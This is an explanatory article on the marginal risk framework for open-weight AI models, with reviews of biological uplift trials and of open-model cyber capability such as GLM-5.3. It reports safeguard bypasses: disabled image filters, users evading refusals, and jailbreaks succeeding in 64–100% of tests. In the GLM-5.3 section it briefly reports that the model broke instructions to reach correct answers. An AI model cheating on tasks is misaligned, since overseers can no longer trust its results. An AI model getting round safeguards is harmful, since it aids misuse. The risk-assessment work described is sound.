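# The Marginal Risk Framework for Open Foundation Models and the Argument That Spreading AI Makes a Rogue AI Inevitable

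## The question and the six-step test

The marginal risk framework is a method for judging how much danger an openly released AI model adds to existing danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* for foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The paper appeared during a dispute over the spread of AI. Some people hold that once powerful AI is cheap and widespread, someone will inevitably build a rogue AI, a system that pursues destructive goals on its own, outside anyone's effective control. Others ask what evidence shows that open models add any danger, when people who would misuse them can already use search engines, older software and closed models. Forecasting where the spread of AI must end is different from measuring what one release changes, but people on both sides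 sometimes use one to answer the other.

### Open and closed models

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds to an input, and then run and modify the model. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off. In early 2024 the usual examples were Meta's Llama 2 (open) and OpenAI's GPT-4 (closed). A more recent open model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. It is the largest open model in the world by parameter count, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The developers of the leading US systems keep their weights private, as Krywko noted in July in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimated in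 May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

Openness comes in degrees. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, split a model into datasets, code and weights, each of which a developer can release or withhold. Kapoor and colleagues knowingly use a cruder definition, calling a model open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer withholds the training data or limits use through a licence. They chose this definition because many of the risks people describe begin when the developer gives up exclusive control of the weights.

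They then name five properties that set open models apart, and trace both the benefits and the risks to them.

- **Broader access.** Developers can restrict who may download a model, but they can rarely enforce the restriction. Meta offered its first LLaMA model in 2023 to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights soon leaked. Skill and computing power still keep many people out. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argue that the largest open models demand so much of both that their misuse is mostly a matter of well-resourced actors.
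- **Greater customizability.** Users can train a model further on their own data (fine-tuning), compress it or cut parts out of it. Fine-tuning also lets them remove safeguards, the measures meant to stop misuse, such as trained refusals. Closed models have a similar weakness where the developer lets customers fine-tune them.
- **Local use.** A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines and send confidential data to nobody.
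- **No recall.** A developer can ask hosting sites to take the weights down, but the copies that people have already downloaded remain, and users can pass them on. Repairs have the same problem: a fix works only where downstream developers choose to install it, as Tse and colleagues observe.
- **Weak monitoring.** By default the developer does not see what people do with the model on their own computers or on rented ones. Companies that specialise in hosting open models do know which models they run, so some monitoring is possible with their help.

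### Where the test came from

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to consult the public on open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its questions in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) on 21 February 2024 and asked for answers by 27 March. Kapoor and colleagues released their paper on 27 February. Two months earlier, several of them had called for attention to marginal risk in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023). In July 2024 Kapoor and colleagues published their work as a position paper at ICML, a large machine learning conference.

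The 25 authors came from 16 organisations, most of them universities and civil society groups. Some worked at organisations with a stake in the answer. Meta and EleutherAI release open models, and Hugging Face and GitHub host them, as NTIA noted. The authors state that their views are not necessarily their employers'. When NTIA reported that July, it adopted marginal risk as its own standard and noted that commenters generally agreed with the approach. It quoted Meta and GitHub in support, but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has no models to release. NTIA (2024) advised monitoring for risks and not restricting the open models then available.

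The paper grew out of a workshop on open foundation models in September 2023. A study published the following month shows why the baseline matters. Gopal and colleagues, at MIT and elsewhere, examined what a malicious user could learn from an open language model about obtaining pandemic-causing pathogens. They concluded that "avoiding model weight proliferation appears to be necessary" to prevent mass harm, but they had not checked how much of the same information a person could find online. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a Stanford HAI summary by the paper's own authors, calls this a cautionary tale. It cites later experiments by RAND and OpenAI that did make the comparison and found no significant advantage for people with a model.

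Marginal risk is therefore the risk with the open model available minus the risk under some baseline, such as web search alone or closed models. A model can add almost no risk to a grave threat, or a great deal to one that was small before. Kapoor and colleagues apply the idea to intentional misuse by people and, in a footnote, set aside AI takeover scenarios.

### The six steps

The steps come from threat modelling, a computer security practice for working out who might attack a system and how. An analyst applies the steps to one misuse vector at a time, meaning one specific way of doing harm with a model.

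**Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse vector, describes how an attacker would carry out the misuse, and specifies who the attacker is and what resources they have. "Open models increase cyber risk" is too broad an answer, because finding software flaws and writing malware need separate analyses, and a lone hacker works differently from a state. Kapoor and colleagues found this fault in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which described malware creation in very broad terms and identified no clear attacker.

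**Existing risk.** How much harm does the threat already do without open models? Disinformation, phishing and attacks on infrastructure all predate them. An answer is weak if it gives only anecdotes. Hazell (2023), who studied the use of language models for spear phishing (fraudulent email tailored to its recipient), gave examples of successful scams but no broader account of the damage they do, so readers can't judge whether cheaper email-writing would add much to the total.

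**Existing defences** can be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like the laws against distributing child sexual abuse material. A phishing email has to get past the mail provider's filters whether a person or a model wrote it. The analyst has to establish how well such defences work, not just list them, and leaving out an important one is worse still. Gopal and colleagues mentioned how few researchers can assemble an influenza virus but left out controls on buying raw materials and on benchtop DNA synthesizers.

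**Evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst now compares the world with open models to the baseline. Open models add little risk if they repeat what is on Wikipedia or produce attacks that existing defences already catch. They add more if they make a new harm practical, or produce a familiar one in such quantity that the police or moderators cannot keep up. If the baseline is closed models, the analyst also has to examine how well their safeguards hold up, since users get around those too. A typical bad answer shows only that a model can do something harmful. Musser (2023) showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues replied that writing probably costs less than running fake accounts and evading moderation.

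**Ease of defending against new risk.** The analyst has to anticipate how defenders will react. Open models can help them, for instance by improving fuzzers, which are programs that look for bugs by feeding software unexpected input. A poor answer proposes remedies without giving any reason to think they would work. Gopal and colleagues suggested legal liability and insurance, but gave no evidence that either would be feasible or effective, especially against well-resourced attackers.

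**Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst writes down what the conclusion depends on: how fast models improve, how cheap they become to run, and how quickly attackers adapt. The fault to look for is leaving these assumptions unstated. Two people can agree on all the current facts about phishing and still disagree about open models because only one expects filters to keep pace. This step also ties the result to a particular time. In Stanford HAI's summary, the authors warn that minimal marginal risk today does not prove that risk will not arise later, once the assumptions change.

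Two of the six steps, existing risk and existing defences, are mostly about society rather than the model. Even a careful laboratory test of a model's abilities can therefore supply only part of an assessment.

### A case of high marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues applied the full test to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software vulnerabilities to be low at the time, but reached a very different conclusion about digitally altered intimate images made without the subject's consent.

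The specific threat is that individuals, or groups that gather on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, use software to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. They target both people they know and public figures.

The existing risk was substantial. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and face-swapping tools became popular in the decade before the paper. One Telegram bot built on such older techniques produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Altered images cause psychological harm, and perpetrators have also used them for extortion.

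Existing defences were weak. The software was already widespread and ran on ordinary consumer devices, and efforts within open-source communities to discourage this use were unlikely to be enough. Defences that limit the circulation of the images were more promising. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.

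The marginal risk step compares open image models with both Photoshop and closed image models. Making sexual images of a particular person in Photoshop takes skill. With an open model, one person can fine-tune a version that produces them, and once that version is available, people with no expertise can use it. Developers of closed models can enforce guardrails against such requests, but users of open models easily get around them. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with filters against sexual content, but users disabled them, and pornography made with offshoots of the model spread quickly, including images that resembled real people. By early 2024, several incidents with clear harm to victims had been documented.

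Defence looked hard, partly because many of the image models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. The paper describes targeting the distribution of the images, and of models tailored to this purpose, as both feasible and warranted. Legislators had proposed penalties, but nobody knew how well those would work, because much of the material moves through anonymous or encrypted channels.

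The main uncertainty was about what cannot be undone. Even if every future model had robust safeguards, people would keep misusing those already released, and moderation by large platforms would not affect small platforms or the dark web.

The assessment found that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for this vector. It relied on real incidents and a description of what the models made easier, without a controlled experiment or a numerical estimate of the risk. That evidence seems sufficient here because the harm had already happened and observers could trace it to the tools. There is no such record for a threat that nobody has yet carried out.

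### Seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to grade earlier research, choosing one study for each of seven misuse vectors. Four are the works by Hazell, Seger, Musser and Gopal. The others are Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) on scams with cloned voices, Lakatos (2023) on intimate imagery, and Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) on child sexual abuse material. The table gives their ratings.

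| Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | absent |
| Seger and colleagues | partial | absent | partial | absent | partial | absent |
| Musser | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | clear |
| Gopal and colleagues | clear | absent | partial | absent | absent | absent |
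| Ovadya and Whittlestone | clear | partial | partial | partial | partial | clear |
| Lakatos | clear | partial | absent | partial | partial | absent |
| Thiel and colleagues | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |

Six of the seven studies are incomplete. Nearly all of them define the threat clearly, but four offer no evidence of marginal risk. Lakatos comes close to completing the test. It links open models to the growing use of services that make intimate images, but does not compare those models with closed ones or with Photoshop. Kapoor and colleagues found the risk considerable for this vector, but the study they reviewed did not establish that on its own.

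Thiel and colleagues give an example of a complete answer. To establish the existing level, they examined online forums for abuse material and found that less than 1% of it was photorealistic and computer-generated. They then showed that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion models, that users had disabled the watermarking, and that more realistic images would make it harder for moderators and police to find real children in need of help. They also assessed the possible defences and their shortcomings.

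According to Kapoor and colleagues, an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it does not by itself show that open models increase the risk to society. Studies did not have to compare open models with anything to qualify for the review, so several lost marks on a question they were not designed to answer. The review also covers only one study per vector, so its figure of six out of seven does not estimate the state of the whole literature. It does support the narrower point that in early 2024 people were citing work of this kind for a conclusion it could not establish. The lack of evidence of marginal risk does not show that the risk is low, either.

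### What the test leaves out

The paper states three limits. The test is not a complete procedure for deciding whether to release a model, because it has no mechanism for weighing the marginal benefits of release against the marginal risk, and it ignores what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. The paper discusses benefits at length elsewhere, among them scientific research, competition and wider influence over how models behave, but they are not part of the test. A low result also does not settle whether to release the model. When NTIA took up the idea, it cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

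The test also covers only known risks. An analyst has to name a threat before taking any further step, so dangers that nobody has thought of never enter the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues call these unknown unknowns and say that addressing them requires other methods.

The last limit is that an assessment can identify who would have to act together to reduce a harm, but cannot make them do so. Reducing the harm from intimate imagery, for example, would take joint action by the developers of open models, social media companies and sites such as CivitAI, where users share customized image models.

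## Measuring what a model adds: the RAND study and later trials

Researchers can test whether a model would help someone carry out a threat, even if nobody has done so yet. In an uplift study, they recruit people with similar backgrounds, randomly assign them to work with or without a model, and give everyone the same task. Uplift is how much better the people with the model perform than those without it. Where possible, the graders do not know who used the model, because their expectations could affect the marks.

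Biological weapons are an obvious subject for such studies because the possible harm is extreme and there were no reported cases of AI-assisted misuse to examine when Walsh (2024) reviewed the early experiments for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The group without a model usually has internet access, since an attacker would have it too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) likewise uses public resources as its baseline.

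### The RAND study

RAND, a US policy research organisation, published one of the first of these experiments in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether the language models of summer 2023 helped non-state attackers plan a biological attack. They wrote four scenarios, each with a different attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company.

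Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had an unnamed model that RAND calls LLM A, and a third had the internet and another unnamed model, LLM B. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. The researchers were not beginners. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models.

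Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged whether the biology was feasible and four judged the operation. They gave initial scores, discussed their disagreements at a two-day meeting and then gave final ones. RAND does not mention hiding from the experts which teams had used a model.

A plan's viability score is the geometric mean of its two feasibility scores, meaning the square root of their product. A plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other gets 2.2, whereas an ordinary average would be 3. RAND chose this measure because an attack needs both parts to work. The viability scores were as follows.

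| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

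RAND also ran three extra teams on the third scenario, all with a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. RAND added the third after seeing other teams struggle to get useful help. Its members had extensive experience with language models but none in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. They had read the published biology research diligently and interpreted it well, and the chat logs and interviews suggested that skill at getting around safeguards did not explain their success.

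Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than access to a model. That is plausible, but the extra teams are weak evidence for it. The best team worked later than the others, and only four experts scored its plan. They did not hold the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The study also had no inexperienced team without a model, so we cannot tell from the two low scores whether a model helps inexperienced people.

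### What the null result allows

The result was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a moderate gain from using a model. Welch's test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally, gives a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the difference between the average scores in the table. At the top of the interval, a model would raise the average score from 3.5 to 4.3, which on RAND's scale still describes a plan with multiple flaws. Mouton and colleagues say they could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would have taken a sample ten times as large.

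The safeguards matter even more for a debate about open models. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its teams went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily but gave useful information in small pieces that the teams then had to check. RAND tested no fine-tuned model and none without guardrails, so the study provides little evidence about an open model whose users have removed the safeguards. RAND notes, however, that such models might have been less capable at the time.

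The teams also only had to write plans, not do the laboratory work, which RAND expected to be harder. The researchers concluded that planning an attack was beyond the models of 2023, but they did not measure how far beyond, so the study gives no basis for predicting how long that would remain true. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk."

RAND understated one of its figures for the existing risk. It counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years but gave the share as 0.0001 percent, apparently because it printed the fraction as if it were a percentage. The correct share is about 0.017 percent, some 170 times as large. Such attacks are still very rare, and their median death toll was zero.

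### OpenAI's study and the dispute over significance

The same month, Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI reported a larger experiment in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). They recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and most finished in about three hours. The expert graders did not know who had used the model.

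Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version and spent time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts might have gained more because of the different model or because of their training, and the study's design cannot separate the two.

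OpenAI called the uplift mild and inconclusive. Its researchers had compared the groups on many measures, and each comparison added a chance of a false positive. They therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, and no difference met the stricter threshold. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only that measure, because they would not have needed the correction. Walsh reported that critics seized on this. OpenAI itself observed that such methods are designed to prevent false alarms, but that in risk testing, missing a real danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. The results seem more consistent with a small gain than with none, but they do not establish its size.

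Walsh thought both organisations had overstated their findings, because making a plan or finding information is only part of creating a threat. He also objected to reducing long answers to single numbers. Two plans in RAND's study could fail for different reasons and get the same score. OpenAI's rubric gave no credit for later steps if a participant missed an early one, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Walsh saw a problem with who does the testing, too. Developers have a conflict of interest, but outside researchers may not have access to unreleased or modified models.

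### Later tests on paper and on computers

Newer models did better in a trial that Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card, the safety document published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the control score.

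Every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic had decided in advance that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 fell below the lower limit, but so narrowly that the company could not rule out the need for stricter protections, and it released the model with them. The groups were small, with margins of 11 to 13 percentage points on each average, but this trial is still more relevant than RAND's to open models. Although Claude is closed, the trial measured what people could do without the safeguards.

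Few developers ran such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven companies and listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, which included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Another RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), reached the much more worrying conclusion that models could already guide a motivated user towards a weapon. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024, including the open Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that they gave accurate guidance through a virology procedure that could apply to dangerous viruses. The paper shows that models could supply more than RAND's earlier study might suggest. But the published summary describes only conversations with models and no comparison with people who had only the internet, so it does not measure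 uplift. Kapoor and colleagues found the same gap in several of the studies they reviewed.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models of mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. The team, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave them eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four problem sets that experts had taken. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

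This is the strongest evidence of uplift among these studies, though it comes from only 57 people. Ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models. Participants also knew which condition they were in, which could have affected their effort.

In November 2026 Reflection AI used an uplift trial to help justify the release of Beam, its first open model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies what the company calls a marginal risk framework. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. The Beam group scored 0.4 on average and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user, with a score of 56, accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

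Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot establish this, because participants relied solely on their assigned model and no group had only the internet for comparison. It offers some evidence that Beam gives little uplift beyond what Kimi K3 gives, but here too refusals complicate the comparison. On a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, and Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Users of an open model could remove its safeguards, but Reflection does not describe doing this to Beam for the trial. The score of 56 also matters more than the median of zero, because one capable attacker may be enough to cause great harm.

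### Trials in the laboratory

All of these studies leave out physical work. A small pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people who had the internet with people who also had ChatGPT. Only one more person finished in the ChatGPT group, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed their samples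 did not know who had used a model.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759. With nine successes, different outcomes for one or two people could have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

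The model group did better on other measures. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the model group reached the step, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and a substantial one, but not an effect as large as the 4.16-fold gain in the computer-based study.

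### Why the two kinds of result differ

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The studies used models of about the same age, so model progress is unlikely to explain the gap.

One reason is that a written answer can earn marks without anyone checking whether it works. In the study by Hong and colleagues, the answers had to work. One task required participants to choose the right materials from a long inventory. Those with models submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to ask for the correct items, because the models often gave them wrong information. An expert might have noticed the errors, but a novice often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, or does not know what to ask next.

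This also limits what can be learned about a model's users from benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to test models. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. Yet nine of the ten novices who used Beam in Reflection's trial scored zero.

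The usual explanation for the rest of the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and watching and that is hard to put into words. Consistent with this, both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Brent and McKelvey think that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The laboratory trial gives them some support, since 55% of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. Tacit knowledge is probably a real obstacle, but the protection it gives seems to vary a lot from task to task.

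Neither kind of study reproduces a real attempt. The laboratory trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the equipment and materials and splitting the process into separate tasks. But its participants were novices who could work only during set hours. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with some university training in biology may benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

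Developers have acted before these questions are settled. In June 2025, OpenAI told reporters that it expected successors to its o3 model to reach its high-risk class for biology, according to Fortune (2025). It later put ChatGPT Agent in that class, as NTI's *Risky Business* describes. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* calls it unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how strong safeguards should be.

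Models have also changed since mid-2025 and increasingly act as agents that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven such agents for RAND and found that they could begin to operate specialist biology software, which could lower the expertise an attacker needs. The study was not an uplift trial, but if an agent can do the computer work itself, a novice's inability to ask the right questions will offer less protection than it did in the earlier studies, though the attacker will still have to do the laboratory work.

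## Choosing what to compare a model with

RAND compared the language models it tested with web search, while Reflection AI compared Beam with another open model. The same model could look risky in one comparison and harmless in the other. Cybersecurity is a good example of how much the choice matters, because Kapoor and colleagues assessed one part of it in 2024 and enough has changed since then to repeat the assessment.

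### The 2024 assessment

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" examines automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. The attackers may be lone hackers, small groups or states. They have an advantage because a single flaw can let them in, while defenders have to deal with every flaw. But attackers had this advantage, and good tools, long before open models. Fuzzers had been finding flaws for years, and Metasploit, a free security-testing framework, also helped automate the search.

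Defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first and fix the flaws they found. They also layered their defences, so that an attacker who got through one would meet another, and some paid outsiders who reported flaws.

Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether these relied on open models. Closed models were not obviously safer. Their developers can monitor use, but they cannot reliably tell a security engineer from a criminal, because both may make the same request. Kapoor and colleagues also expected AI to strengthen the defence, because defenders can see more of what happens inside their own systems than attackers can. Google, for example, already used language models in its VirusTotal service to explain what malware does.

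They rated the marginal risk as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

### How far open models trail closed ones

As long as the most capable models are closed, their developers can let defenders use them first. How long that advantage lasts depends on how quickly open models catch up. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two open models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and looked at how old the closed models with similar results were.

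On 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far through it as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

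The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

The networks had no active defenders, so the models would probably do worse against a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

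A gap in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat them. In July open models were still far behind on at least one measure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used ExploitBench, a test in which a model has to write working code that attacks Chrome's JavaScript engine through known flaws. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the open model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

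### GLM-5.3 and the dispute over it

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had trained it specifically to find security flaws, by having it practise in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because it thought the model was so capable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. It did less well at building exploits, scoring 54.4% against a closed competitor's 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

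During the delay, selected security partners tested the model. Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this kind of work, and the requirement has no end date.

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most cyber-capable open model. The security firm Irregular reached a similar view in October. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, but still trailed the leading closed models. In separate tests, Irregular also found that the model broke instructions to reach correct answers, according to *Open-weight AI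 model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Anthropic found a much smaller difference on one important task. On 29 September it reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because of this ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports tests of the models' safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded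 that the release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, but noted that defenders could use the model too.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells models whose safeguards did well in this comparison, so it has an interest in the result. CAISI and Irregular independently support the claim that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable, but Irregular's tests do not suggest that it has caught up with the best closed models in general.

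Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who advocates open models, replied in October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is a fair objection to treating a test score as a measure of harm. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the AI-made exploits seen in real use were still poor when GLM-5.2 came out in June. But GLM-5.3 had been available for only weeks when Lambert replied, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, so the lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence that there were none.

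In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, but it does not show how much of the rise came from that model. Attacks that are not novel can still add marginal risk, especially for organisations with poor security.

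### One model, three baselines

If the baseline is a world without AI, an attacker still has fuzzers, Metasploit and whatever skill they can learn or hire. These tools help people find flaws, but GLM-5.3 can also build a complete exploit on its own, a later stage of an attack than the one Kapoor and colleagues rated. The model adds a great deal of capability over this baseline. How much harm it adds is less certain, because Anthropic and Irregular tested the model by itself and did not run an uplift trial with people.

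A comparison with closed models should count only the help that a particular attacker could actually get from them. On capability alone, GLM-5.3 might seem to add almost nothing, because Mythos Preview already built slightly more exploits. But most attackers cannot get Mythos Preview, and the closed models they can get have safeguards. GLM-5.3 therefore adds a lot for someone with no access to an unrestricted closed model, and less for someone who can buy stolen access to one.

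The safeguards on closed models may also matter more than they did in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that developers could separate malicious requests from legitimate ones, and this is still hard. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks that showed no sign of a bad purpose. Registration avoids part of this problem because the developer checks who is asking as well as what they ask. Registration cannot protect an open model once anyone can download the weights.

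The remaining baseline is the set of open models already released. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits at more than double that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That is a large gain for models released two months apart. But GLM-5.2 was no longer the strongest open model for this work when GLM-5.3 was released. Kimi K3 had scored 32% on ExploitBench in a test by CAISI, about 1.5 times GLM-5.2's score, so GLM-5.3's gain over Kimi K3 was presumably smaller. Now that GLM-5.3 is available, another open model of equal ability would add almost nothing relative to this baseline.

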